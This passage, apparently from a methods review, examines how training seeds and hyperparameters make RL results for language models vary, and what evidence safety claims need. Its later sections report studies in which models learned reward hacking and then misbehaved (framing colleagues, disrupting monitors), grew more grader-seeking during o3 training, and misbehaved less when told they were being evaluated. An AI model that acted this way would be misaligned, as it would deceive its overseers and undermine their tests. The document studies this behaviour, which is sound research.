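Most recent studies of reinforcement learning for language models use problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known final answer. This removes the reward model as a source of variation. Many also replace PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

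The largest study of settings is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They followed the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solved, $R_C$, as computation $C$ increased, and fitted the curve

$$R_C - R_0 = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. In three independent runs of their final recipe on a model with 8 billion parameters, the fitted ceiling varied by at most 0.015 either way. They rounded this to 0.02 and used it as the margin for judging other changes.

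| Change | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision in the last layer (early recipe) | 0.52 → 0.61 |
| 2,048 answers per update instead of 768 | 0.610 → 0.645 |
| Longer limit on answers (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 0.610 → 0.645 |
| 8, 16, 24 or 32 answers per prompt | 0.585, 0.610, 0.590, 0.595 |

Numerical precision can have a surprisingly large effect. One set of machines generates the answers and another updates the model, and small differences in their arithmetic give slightly different probabilities for the same token. These differences distort the update, which depends on the ratio of those probabilities. In the final recipe, however, changing the precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. The effect of precision depended on the other training choices, as the effect of batch normalization did in the price duopoly.

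A short test can also favour the wrong setting. With 768 answers per update, the model made half its total gain in about 2,500 GPU-hours. With 2,048, it took about 10,900 GPU-hours to make half its gain, but its final performance was higher. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable only after 6,000 GPU-hours, well beyond the roughly 4,000 that Khatri and colleagues used for each initial comparison.

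GRPO and a variant called DAPO limit each update by *clipping*, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability once it has grown by more than a set fraction. Changing DAPO's upper limit changed both the speed of learning and the performance ceiling. An alternative called CISPO gave nearly the same results with limits of 4, 5 and 8. Another, GSPO, was also insensitive to its limit once this had the right order of magnitude, but it was still unreliable, as several runs suddenly collapsed partway through training.

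The margin of 0.02 may be too small for the less stable recipes, because all three repeats used the most stable one. It is rough even for the final recipe. Khatri and colleagues describe the curves for different numbers of answers per prompt as essentially unchanged, although their ceilings differ by up to 0.025.

Their recipes had no KL penalty, so evidence on its weight must come from smaller experiments. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that a KL weight of 0.04 markedly reduced the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, although lowering the weight beyond some point brought no further gain. DeepSeek had used the same weight for a 7-billion-parameter model, but with 64 answers per prompt, compared with at most eight in the paper's experiments. In those experiments, a higher learning rate improved accuracy but made training less stable,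 so the choice depends on whether the experimenter cares more about the best result or a predictable one.

*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes 18 training runs of a small agent that uses websites. The runs varied the learning rate, KL weight, clipping limit, starting model and seed, and the learning rate determined whether training failed. Testing every combination of just two values for each of these five factors would take 32 runs, so the 18 runs could easily have missed interactions between the factors.

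*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* compares PPO, GRPO and DPO on summarisation and on a dataset of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Because all three algorithms are sensitive to their hyperparameters, the researchers ran an extensive sweep and put the best run of each in the main text, which is all that many readers see. Even these runs earned much less reward than the estimated maximum for the same KL divergence. The comparison indicates what the algorithms can achieve after tuning, but someone who uses one of them with untested settings should expect a worse result.

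### Training seeds in reasoning models

*WinDOM* (2026) uses GRPO to train models to locate items on a computer screen. The training seed determines which 8,000 prompts are used, their order, and which answers the model samples during training. Every run started from the same model, and the finished models always gave their most probable answer, so any differences came from training. Across three seeds, accuracy varied by 0.9 points on familiar material and by 0.6 and 0.4 points on two other tests.

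Other evidence comes mostly from the appendices of papers about new methods. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) and *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) cover mathematics, and *QLPO* (2026) aims to shorten a model's reasoning. *SD-Search* (2026) trains models to answer questions with a search tool, and *MLToolBench* (2026) trains agents to do machine-learning work.

| Study | Training seeds | Outcome | Standard deviation |
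|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 3 | Average of six mathematics tests | 0.4 to 0.6 points |
| *Bringing Value Models Back* | 3 | Average of six mathematics tests | about 0.4 points |
| *QLPO* | 3 | Average of five tests | 0.4 to 0.7 points |
| *SD-Search* | 5 | Exact answers, averaged over tests | 0.8 points |
| *MLToolBench* | 3 | Tasks completed | 1.0 point |

These estimates are imprecise, but they are similar enough to suggest a typical value of about half a point for averages over several mathematics tests. Single runs of two equally good methods would then differ by up to 1.4 points 95 percent of the time, so a smaller gain from one run of each method is weak evidence of an improvement.

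That value doesn't apply to other projects. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports a standard deviation between runs of about 5 points, ten times as large. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the variation from training was about twice the usual sampling error. The studies in the table may also be a favourable selection, since researchers have more reason to publish a seed comparison that supports their main result.

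The spread in accuracy across runs also doesn't show how much other outcomes vary. In *QLPO*, GRPO runs with a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.7 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but the average length of their answers varied by about 12 percent. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the largest models' main score varied by less than half a point, while one version's rate of exceeding its time or memory limits was 17.3 percent with a standard deviation of 1.3. Averaging over tests also hides variation. Three GRPO runs in *Bringing Value Models Back* ranged from 24.2 to 26.5 percent on one competition's problems, although their overall averages were within 0.8 points of each other.

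Which seed a paper features can change its conclusion. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant that gives more credit for unusual correct solutions. In the main experiment, which used seed 42, the variant scored 1.0 points higher on the first attempt. With the other two seeds, it scored 0.1 and 0.5 points lower. With 256 attempts at each problem, the variant scored 2.3 to 4.4 points higher across all three seeds, and seed 42 again gave the largest gain. The evidence that the variant is better is therefore fairly convincing for many attempts but not for the first.

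*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how consistently a model answers different presentations of the same problem. Changing the training seed moved the consistency score by 1.3 to 2.8 points, as much as the reward change the researchers were testing. The main text reports the seed with the better consistency score, but the other seed had higher accuracy.

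Using the same seeds for both methods can remove some of this noise. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, a new method beat GRPO on the smaller model by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points across three matched seeds. The standard deviation of these differences is 0.17 points, compared with about 0.76 if the runs had been unrelated. Three pairs are too few to be sure, but matching seeds seems to have helped much more here than it did for Reveron-Fonseca's grid-searching agents.

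The seed may also matter more in some types of training than in others. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested how training on politically slanted text affects a model's agreement with party positions, using three seeds, three models and five sequences of training stages. DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed. A likely reason is that DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while a GRPO model learns from its own answers, so a small early difference changes the later training data. Whether a DPO stage also stabilised later GRPO training depended on the model and the measure. *SD-Search* describes supervised training as slightly more stable than reinforcement learning, but its standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.8 points are too close to establish a difference with only five seeds.

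### Gains that shrink on retesting

A model that samples its answers can score differently each time it is tested, even without further training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) studied this variation by retesting published models under common conditions. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, one extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Over ten repeats, a small model released by DeepSeek averaged 28.7 percent with a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

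Several groups had trained this model further with reinforcement learning. The Open-RS project had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on some tests, but its three models scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 percent in the retest, and the improvement was not significant. Only DeepScaleR had robust gains across tests. It scored 37.0 percent on the 2024 problems and 30.3 percent on the 2025 problems, where the original model scored 22.3 percent.

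Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that running the same model on different computer clusters changed its score by up to 8 points. The sampling temperature, prompt format and limit on answer length affected scores too. For example, if the length limit cuts off the original model's answers, its score falls and any later training looks more effective than it was.

Reinforcement learning clearly improved models that had not been trained to follow instructions. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, a method called Oat-Zero raised one such model's score from 64.3 to 79.4 percent. But the developer's own instruction-trained version of that model scored 82.9 percent, so how large the improvement looks depends on the baseline.

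Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the tests but not the training, so their results apply only to the particular published models they tested. With another seed, DeepScaleR's training might have produced a weaker model, and a method that failed might have succeeded. Finding out requires new training runs, not just more tests of the existing models.

*DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that try to improve GRPO by choosing more useful prompts or answers, or by giving them more weight. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model in 13 configurations, using the same 12 seeds for each, and tested it without random sampling. Ordinary GRPO raised the average score by 7.76 points. None of the eight methods that selected or reweighted answers was clearly better than treating all answers alike, and none of the three that adjusted the mix of subjects during training was clearly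 better than an equal mix.

The averages of the eight methods differed by up to 0.97 points. If single runs had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, chance alone would produce about that much difference between eight equally good methods. The experiment could have missed a gain of a few tenths of a point, so it doesn't show that the methods are equivalent. But with fewer seeds, one of them could easily have looked like an improvement.

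Changing the tests could also change which run looked best. Liang and colleagues ranked nine runs of another model twice, once by 12 tests in mathematics, logic and science, and once by six tests mostly in mathematics. The correlation between the rankings was −0.33. The rankings clearly don't agree, though nine runs are too few to provide good evidence that they are opposed.

### Counterparts of the pricing hyperparameters

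Some of the hyperparameters in the pricing experiments have close relatives in language-model training.

| Pricing experiments | Nearest counterpart | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Noise schedule | Sampling temperature during training, entropy bonus | Little evidence from repeated runs |
| Replay buffer | Updates per batch, age of the answers, stores of old answers | Limiting the age to 4 or 8 updates worked equally well |
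| Actor and critic learning rates | Policy learning rate, plus the critic's in PPO | Determined failure in the 18-run web-agent grid |
| Normalization inside the networks | Normalization of rewards or advantages | Little effect on the ceiling, but can shorten answers |
| Discount factor | Usually 1, because the reward comes at the end | Rarely varied |
| Number of firms and rivals' settings | None with a single learner | Not applicable |

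Economists usually reduce exploration noise in pricing experiments on a fixed schedule, whereas a language model explores by always sampling its answers, and Huang and colleagues kept the temperature at 0.7 throughout training. The entropy of the answers, a measure of their randomness, still tends to fall as the model becomes more confident, unless an entropy bonus counteracts this. But entropy was a poor guide to performance in the experiments of Khatri and colleagues, where runs with 2,048 answers per update performed much better than runs with 768, despite almost identical entropy at each step.

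Old data is probably less harmful here than in a duopoly, because a fixed reward model or answer checker would give an old answer the same score. The policy has changed since then, but PPO and related algorithms partly correct for this by comparing the answer's old and new probabilities. The way old answers are reused can still affect results. *DyJR* (2026) compares three ways of replaying them, with three runs each, and their average scores ranged from 31.8 to 34.1 percent.

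Other hyperparameters have no counterpart in a simple pricing experiment. The KL weight makes sense only because RLHF starts with a capable model and the experimenter wants the trained model to stay close to it, whereas the pricing programs start with no information about the market. A price duopoly also has no reward model, since the market formula gives each firm's profit exactly. A sweep copied from the pricing studies would therefore omit two of the main sources of variation in RLHF.

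### Variation that nobody has measured

No one appears to have trained several reward models, trained several policies on each at more than one hyperparameter setting, and had people judge the results. Such an experiment would show how much of the variation comes from the reward model, how much comes from policy training, and whether the proportions change with the KL weight. Five reward models with five policy seeds each would take 25 policy runs per setting. Eisenstein and colleagues came closest to the reward-model part of this experiment, but their reward models had at most 3 billion parameters, and there is no comparable study of pretraining seeds for much larger reward models.

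Studies of policy training usually vary either the seed or the settings, but not both. Nothing like Graf and colleagues' learning-rate grids exists for a large language model. Liang and colleagues used 12 seeds but kept the main training settings fixed. Khatri and colleagues compared many settings but repeated only one of them, and they did their largest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, only once. Most seed comparisons also start from a single fine-tuned model, as *MLToolBench* acknowledges, so they don't capture any variation from earlier training stages.

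The same gap exists in alignment research. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examines an extra stage of training meant to shape a model's motivations. Most of its results come from a single trained model, because testing one model many times takes far less compute than retraining it. The researchers repeated the final fine-tuning for one type of model, but the variation between training runs remains unknown for most of their results.

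## What different safety claims need from repeated training

The number of training runs that a safety result needs depends on the claim. One run is enough to show that a training procedure can produce a harmful behaviour, but it gives almost no information about how often this happens.

| Claim about a training procedure | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It can produce the behaviour | One sound run, with a control |
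| It produces the behaviour at a certain rate | Many seeds |
| It does not produce the behaviour | Many seeds and settings, and a test that can detect the behaviour |
| A new method reduces the behaviour | Repeated runs of both methods, with equal effort spent on tuning each |

### Showing that a behaviour is possible

One example is enough to prove that something can happen, so researchers who want to show only that may report their most striking run, as long as they say they selected it. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported such an example. Their models learned *reward hacking* during reinforcement learning, which here meant passing the automatic checks on programming tasks without solving the tasks. The same models then misbehaved in unrelated tests.

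Because outsiders have no access to Anthropic's models or training environments, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In one part, they described ways to cheat in the prompt and told the models not to use them, but all four models learned to cheat at most of the KL weights tested. The resulting misalignment was less consistent, though one 32-billion-parameter model misbehaved 27 percent of the time in a test called Frame Colleague. This supports the claim that cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour outside Anthropic's systems.

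Evidence from a single run is sound only if the experimenter has ruled out other explanations for the result. Golechha and colleagues trained control models with the same procedure but no opportunity to cheat, and one control also became slightly more misaligned. They also replaced the original scoring criteria, which had counted gibberish and confused answers from small models as misaligned.

The number of attempts still matters when an effect is small. At the usual 5 percent significance level, someone who tests 24 unaffected models will get about one false alarm on average.

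### Estimating how often it happens

In another part of the experiment, Golechha and colleagues left the cheats out of the prompt. They first trained each model on invented documents that described the cheats, then ran reinforcement learning with two seeds per model. Only the two Olmo models learned to cheat.

| Model and seed | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption | Overall misalignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
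| 7 billion parameters, seed 1 | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| 7 billion parameters, seed 2 | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| 32 billion parameters, seed 1 | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| 32 billion parameters, seed 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The overall scores understate how much the seeds differ. In both models, seed 1 did worse on Frame Colleague and seed 2 did worse on Monitor Disruption, so the differences partly cancel out.

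Two seeds show that the misbehaviour wasn't confined to one run, but they are too few to establish a rate. The smaller model's average on Frame Colleague is 52 percent, and the usual 95 percent interval for two runs is plus or minus 165 percentage points, which covers every possible rate from 0 to 100 percent. When Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with the prompt, the same model's two seeds scored 44 and 71 percent, and this time seed 2 was worse.

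For all but one run, they also chose by hand which checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) to test, picking one from shortly after cheating had peaked. That is a sensible way to look for an example, but estimating a rate requires a rule fixed in advance, such as testing every run after the same number of steps.

The choice of test questions can change the measured rate of misbehaviour as much as the seed does. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the study that discovered the effect reported a rate of 20 percent on eight questions selected for interesting behaviour. The rate was 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) add in *Not All Misalignment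 Is Alike* that the choice of judge and the threshold for a bad answer affect the result. They tested eight models and 13 training datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

A rate claim is more convincing when it rests on hundreds of runs, though the runs may not be independent. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) examines whether repeated fine-tuning on model-generated text strengthens a trait planted in a model. In one set of experiments, the trait grew stronger in 12 of 270 trials, or 4.4 percent, with an exact 95 percent interval of about 2 to 8 percent. That interval assumes the trials are independent, but whether a trait grew stronger depended on the settings. For one model, two traits grew stronger with a sample size of 30 but stayed level or faded with 50. The true uncertainty is therefore larger, and 4.4 percent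 is an average over the models, traits and sample sizes in the sweep. The paper calls the result reassuring only if it generalises to other traits and kinds of training.

### Why runs with the same setting can diverge

A model has to try a behaviour before reinforcement learning can reward it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a behaviour then spreads under GRPO, with a formula borrowed from population genetics. If a behaviour appears in a share $\pi$ of the answers and its average advantage over the group is $\bar{A}$, each batch raises the logarithm of its weight by

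$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A},$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. Advantages average zero within a group. If the behaviour scores $g$ standard deviations above the alternatives, then $\bar{A} = g(1-\pi)$, and the increase is proportional to $g\,\pi(1-\pi)$. A behaviour that appears in one answer in 1,000 therefore grows about 250 times more slowly, by this measure, than one that appears in half of them.

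Chance matters most while the behaviour is rare. If a behaviour occurs in one of every 1,000 answers, a batch of 512 answers has a 40 percent chance of containing at least one example. Of two training runs that differ only in seed, one may produce several examples early and begin to reinforce them, while the other produces none for many batches. If both runs stop at the same step, one model may show the behaviour often and the other hardly at all.

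Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, shows how much results can vary between training runs. Zhong had a 2-billion-parameter model grade its own answers from 0 to 9 during GRPO, with two versions of the grading question and 30 seeds for each. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. Before training, the model always identified itself correctly. Afterwards, some of the trained models took on other identities, including "the Guardian Angel of China", and many claimed to have feelings, although many would also answer yes to any question. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a reward with no fixed criteria probably allows more variation than a normal one. Still, someone who had trained only one seed could have attributed that model's persona to self-grading.

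Researchers might need fewer runs if they could predict which traits training will favour. The *Beam* report compares predictions made before reinforcement learning with the reward gains achieved in 318 post-training runs. It finds that the starting model helps predict later behaviour, but a behaviour's frequency can change greatly during training. Predictions improved when they combined a behaviour's initial frequency with its advantage under the reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make traits spread, and tests it on several training pipelines and models.

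The best evidence for a claim about causes is a correct prediction for runs that were not used to develop the theory. Even a good theory needs an estimate of how often the starting model shows the behaviour. If 1,000 answers from that model contain no examples, the frequency could still be as high as 0.37 percent, which would mean almost two examples in an average batch of 512.

### When no run shows the behaviour

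If a behaviour appears in none of $R$ runs, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate goes from zero to $1 - 0.025^{1/R}$.

| Runs, none with the behaviour | Highest rate in the 95 percent interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 370 | 1.0% |

After three clean training runs, a failure rate of 71 percent is unlikely, because it would produce three clean runs only 2.5 percent of the time. But a failure rate of 20 percent would produce them about half the time, and few people would call a training procedure with that failure rate safe.

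Each run also needs enough testing before it can be called clean. A model that gives 300 acceptable answers and no bad ones could still give a bad answer up to 1.2 percent of the time. So "no bad outcome in 20 runs" means that no run misbehaved often enough for the test to detect.

Spreading the runs over several settings can reveal problems that do not appear at the default. Suppose an unsafe behaviour always appears at one tenth of the settings people might use and never at the rest. If the default is not in that tenth, 20 seeds at the default will never reveal the behaviour. One run at each of 20 randomly chosen settings will miss it 12 percent of the time, and two seeds at each of ten randomly chosen settings will miss it 35 percent of the time.

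If every setting instead fails on one seed in ten, all three designs miss the problem 12 percent of the time. So for a fixed number of runs, training one seed at each of many random settings is never worse at detecting a failure than training several seeds at fewer random settings. With one seed per setting, the bounds in the table apply to the average failure rate over the population of settings. Once a failure appears, the experimenter can rerun that setting with more seeds to see whether the setting or the seed caused it.

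In a study of emergent misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two seeds for each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three others did so with one. The paper's text gives the number of models that never showed the effect as six, but its table lists seven. The results across 12 models are reasonable evidence that the effect is far from universal, but two clean runs of any one apparently unaffected model are compatible with a failure rate of up to 84 percent.

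The yes-or-no labels also hide some of the similarity between runs. On a ten-point scale, one Llama run scored 0.99 points worse than its control and counted as unaffected, while a Qwen run that scored 1.02 points worse was highly significant. Consistent misalignment appeared only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, so finding none in small models is weak evidence that larger ones are unaffected.

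Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, make an absence claim about settings. They tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task and found no strong examples of runs that learned the task at least as well but stayed better aligned. This is useful evidence about the schedules they tried, but one good run with another schedule would disprove a claim about all schedules.

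A claim that a behaviour is absent also needs a test that would detect the behaviour if it were present. The two GPT-OSS models that Golechha and colleagues trained on documents never learned to cheat, so their later behaviour provides no evidence about whether cheating leads to misalignment. One way to check that a test can find a trait is to deliberately give a model that trait and then run the test on it.

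### Comparing methods fairly

A claim that a new method reduces a behaviour depends as much on the old method's results as on the new one's. Suppose two methods are equally good and the rate of harmful answers varies between hyperparameter settings with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If researchers try 20 settings of the new method and use the old one at a typical setting, the new method's best rate will be about 9 points lower than the old method's rate on average. The improvement may be real and reproducible, but the old method would have improved just as much if researchers had searched its settings equally carefully.

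Equal tuning effort means trying the same number of settings for each method or model, choosing between them by the same criterion, and rerunning each winner with the same number of fresh seeds. The hyperparameters themselves can differ, because a learning rate that suits one method or model may be bad for another. In *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026), Samyani and Jozdien tried to reproduce an OpenAI result in which reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness improved alignment more broadly. They succeeded with one 20-billion-parameter model but got much weaker results with others. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for the other models, and that newer models had less room to improve. But all the runs used the same learning rate, so poor tuning could also explain the weaker results.

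The old method needs repeated runs too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* treats rerunning an unchanged recipe with new seeds as the control condition for every comparison. Without this control, the researchers had been assuming that the old recipe would get the same score if they ran it again.

*Inoculation prompting* tells a model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that learning to cheat no longer means defying its instructions. Anthropic had found that this limited the spread of misbehaviour. Golechha and colleagues compared six prompts, with one training run for each, and on each of two tests the most misaligned run used an inoculation prompt. But in their other experiment, seeds of the same model differed by 26 points on one of those tests, so chance could easily have decided which prompt looked worst.

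Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping training early as a simpler remedy for emergent misalignment. In seven combinations of model and seed that became misaligned, they found the last checkpoint that was not significantly worse than the control. At those checkpoints, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the task, and at least 90 percent in five of the seven cases.

This is good evidence that the models learned most of the task before becoming clearly misaligned. It is weaker evidence for a stopping rule, because the researchers chose each run's checkpoint after seeing that run's results. For one Qwen model, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a rule based on the first seed would have stopped the second run too late. A fair test would choose a rule on some seeds, apply it to new ones, and include an equivalence test against the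 control. With five successes in seven cases, the exact 95 percent interval for the success rate is 29 to 96 percent, without accounting for some cases sharing a model.

Early stopping is consistent with the result of Zhang and colleagues, because they looked for better alignment at the same or lower training loss, and stopping early usually means accepting a higher loss. A report on a safety method should therefore give task performance alongside the harmful behaviour. Otherwise, a method could appear to work only because the model learned less.

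The training data can matter as much as the method. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a few examples of good behavior seemed to remove misalignment almost immediately. But after the researchers evened out a seemingly minor property of the data without changing its meaning, the models repeatedly became misaligned and then realigned. A comparison using only the original data would have made the remedy look much more reliable.

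### Four checkpoints from one run

Some studies follow a behaviour through training by testing several checkpoints from one run, which are easy to mistake for separate runs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, to see whether the model had become a *reward-seeker*. A reward-seeker acts on what it believes its grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else.

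Researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and another authority, such as the users, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences, so the copies' code would differ if both followed the grader. Covering three features of coding style and six pairs of authorities in both directions took 36 fine-tunes per checkpoint. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

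An early checkpoint broke an explicit promise 40 percent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 percent of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the rates were 87 and 9 percent, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

Each of these rates comes from one fine-tune and about 300 answers, and the published intervals cover only the variation between answers. Højmark and colleagues checked the variation between fine-tunes by repeating one setting five times, on a smaller model and with an earlier recipe, and the final rates ranged from 82 to 86 percent. They acknowledge that this range understates the variation, because any two of the five sets of documents shared more than 80 percent of their contents. Even so, if repeated fine-tunes had a standard deviation of 5 points, about twice what the check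 suggests, the change between checkpoints would have a standard deviation of 10 points, which is far too small to explain an increase of 62 points.

The study therefore gives strong evidence that this o3 run became more reward-seeking on these tests. It also supports the abstract's claim that reinforcement learning *can* increase reward-seeking. It can't show how often that happens, because all four checkpoints come from one training run, and testing more checkpoints from that run wouldn't help. Højmark and colleagues list this among their limitations. OpenAI's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), says that the checkpoints come from one run but leaves out the warning that other runs could differ.

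In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji applied the method to Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning, and the effect did not replicate. This doesn't refute the o3 result, since the models and their training differ. It also doesn't show that Olmo's training is safe in general. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and fine-tuning extensively before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean the method needs more adjustment. They checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it identified the right authority in most cases. Running the same check on Olmo would make the negative result more informative.

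### If only one model is deployed

A company usually releases one model, and people never use the models that other seeds would have produced. For claims about the released model, such as "this model gave harmful answers to 0.1 percent of our test questions", the company should spend its effort on testing that model rather than on repeated training. Ten more training runs would not change the model's weights or improve the estimate. If the company trained several candidates and picked the one with the best safety score, it would need new test questions, but not new runs.

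Repeated training becomes relevant to the released model when the tests might miss a flaw. Suppose that 20 percent of runs of a training recipe produce a hidden flaw, and that the tests catch it 90 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. A model that passes still has a 2.4 percent chance of being flawed. If only 2 percent of runs produced the flaw, that chance would be 0.2 percent. What we should infer from a passed test therefore depends on how often the recipe produces the flaw. Estimating that rate requires examining the other runs more thoroughly, since a flaw that escapes every test would go undetected in them too.

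Models that recognise tests make this problem worse. Golechha and colleagues found that telling a misaligned model it was being evaluated reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to act ethically. They tested only two models and are not confident in the result, but a reward-seeking model would have an obvious reason to behave better during tests.

Companies may also use models that they haven't released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Tests of the final checkpoint come too late to catch these risks. This is a reason to test earlier checkpoints, but not by itself a reason to repeat the whole training run.

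The objection fails for claims about a training method or the next model. A company that retrains with new data, a larger network or another seed gets a model that nobody has tested yet, and the previous model's good behaviour shows only that one run succeeded. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists two separate things that developers must be able to show: that training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers, and that strong tests find no tendency to do so. Passing the tests is evidence for the second claim, but a model could pass them even if its training had rewarded subversion.

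Companies don't always make clear which claim they mean. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that they rarely make structured, standardised safety claims that others could verify or falsify. "Our training prevents deception" is a claim about every model the training might produce. If a company has trained and tested one model, its evidence supports the narrower claim that this model did not deceive anyone in those tests.

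## What to report, what it costs and whether to require it

A company that trained only one model can't report how often its training works, but it can describe how it arrived at that model, which takes almost no extra work. Reporting more than that requires new training runs, so the procedure below has three tiers. Researchers can stop at any tier if they word their claim to match it.

### Three tiers of reporting

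The *basic record* belongs in every report, even one about a single run. It has four parts.

1. Every setting the researchers tried, including in preliminary work, and the criterion they used to choose the final one.
2. The number of runs they started, including any that crashed, collapsed or ended early.
3. The convergence criterion and the rule for choosing which checkpoint to test.
4. The result of each run, listed by seed. Readers can calculate an average from individual results, but they can't recover the individual results from an average.

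Researchers with enough compute for more runs can do a *tuned comparison*. They first use a small model to sweep the few hyperparameters most likely to matter, which in RLHF would usually include the learning rate and the KL weight, and try the same number of settings for each method. They then train the full-sized model at each method's chosen setting with fresh seeds, and base their estimate only on those runs.

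Besides finding the best setting, the sweep shows how easily others could choose one. According to Patterson and colleagues, a flat curve over a wide range of values means they will have little trouble, while a steep curve means they might. When a study covers several tasks, it also helps to choose one setting for all of them. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated this approach and separate tuning for each environment, using 250 runs of every combination of setting, environment and algorithm. With separate tuning, the chosen learning rates varied widely from one repetition to the next. Choosing one setting for all environments gave a much narrower range, so the conclusions were steadier.

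The *range test* is for claims that a method works in general or that a behaviour is absent. It gives the share of settings at which the finding holds and the result at the worst setting. The sensitivity measure Φ can't replace it, because Φ compares only the best settings. Someone who claims only that a behaviour is possible needs to report only the basic record, provided they have a sound control.

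### An invented example

All figures in this example are invented. Researchers have modified RLHF to stop an assistant from agreeing with users' false statements. They train a 7-billion-parameter model, test it on 1,000 false statements, and report that the new method cuts false agreement from 24 to 9 percent. Their basic record looks like this.

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Settings tried | New method: eight, with one run each. Ordinary RLHF: the default only |
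| How they chose | Lowest false agreement on the 1,000 test statements |
| Runs started | 13, of which one collapsed into repeated words during the search |
| Convergence criterion | Reward minus KL penalty changes by less than 0.05 over the last 200 updates |
| Checkpoint tested | The last one |
| New method, chosen setting | 9% (the run that won the search), 15%, 18% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 24%, 19%, 23% |

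The 9 percent comes from the best run in the search, so it is probably too low. The other two seeds average 16.5 percent, compared with 22 percent for ordinary RLHF. The difference is 5.5 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.7 to 12.7, so the researchers can now say only that the new method may reduce false agreement. Readers can also see that the researchers searched eight settings of the new method and one of the old.

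For the tuned comparison, the researchers draw 20 settings at random, with learning rates from $3 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$ and KL weights from 0.01 to 0.2. They train a 1-billion-parameter model at each setting with both methods and three seeds, and choose each method's best setting on a separate set of statements. Ten fresh runs of the full-sized model per method give these rates of false agreement, in percent:

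| Method | Ten fresh seeds, sorted (invented) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 9, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 18, 20, 22 | 15 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 12, 15, 17, 17, 18, 19, 21, 22, 24, 25 | 19 |

The difference is now 4 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. With both methods well tuned, the researchers can claim a modest improvement, about a quarter of the 15 points they first reported.

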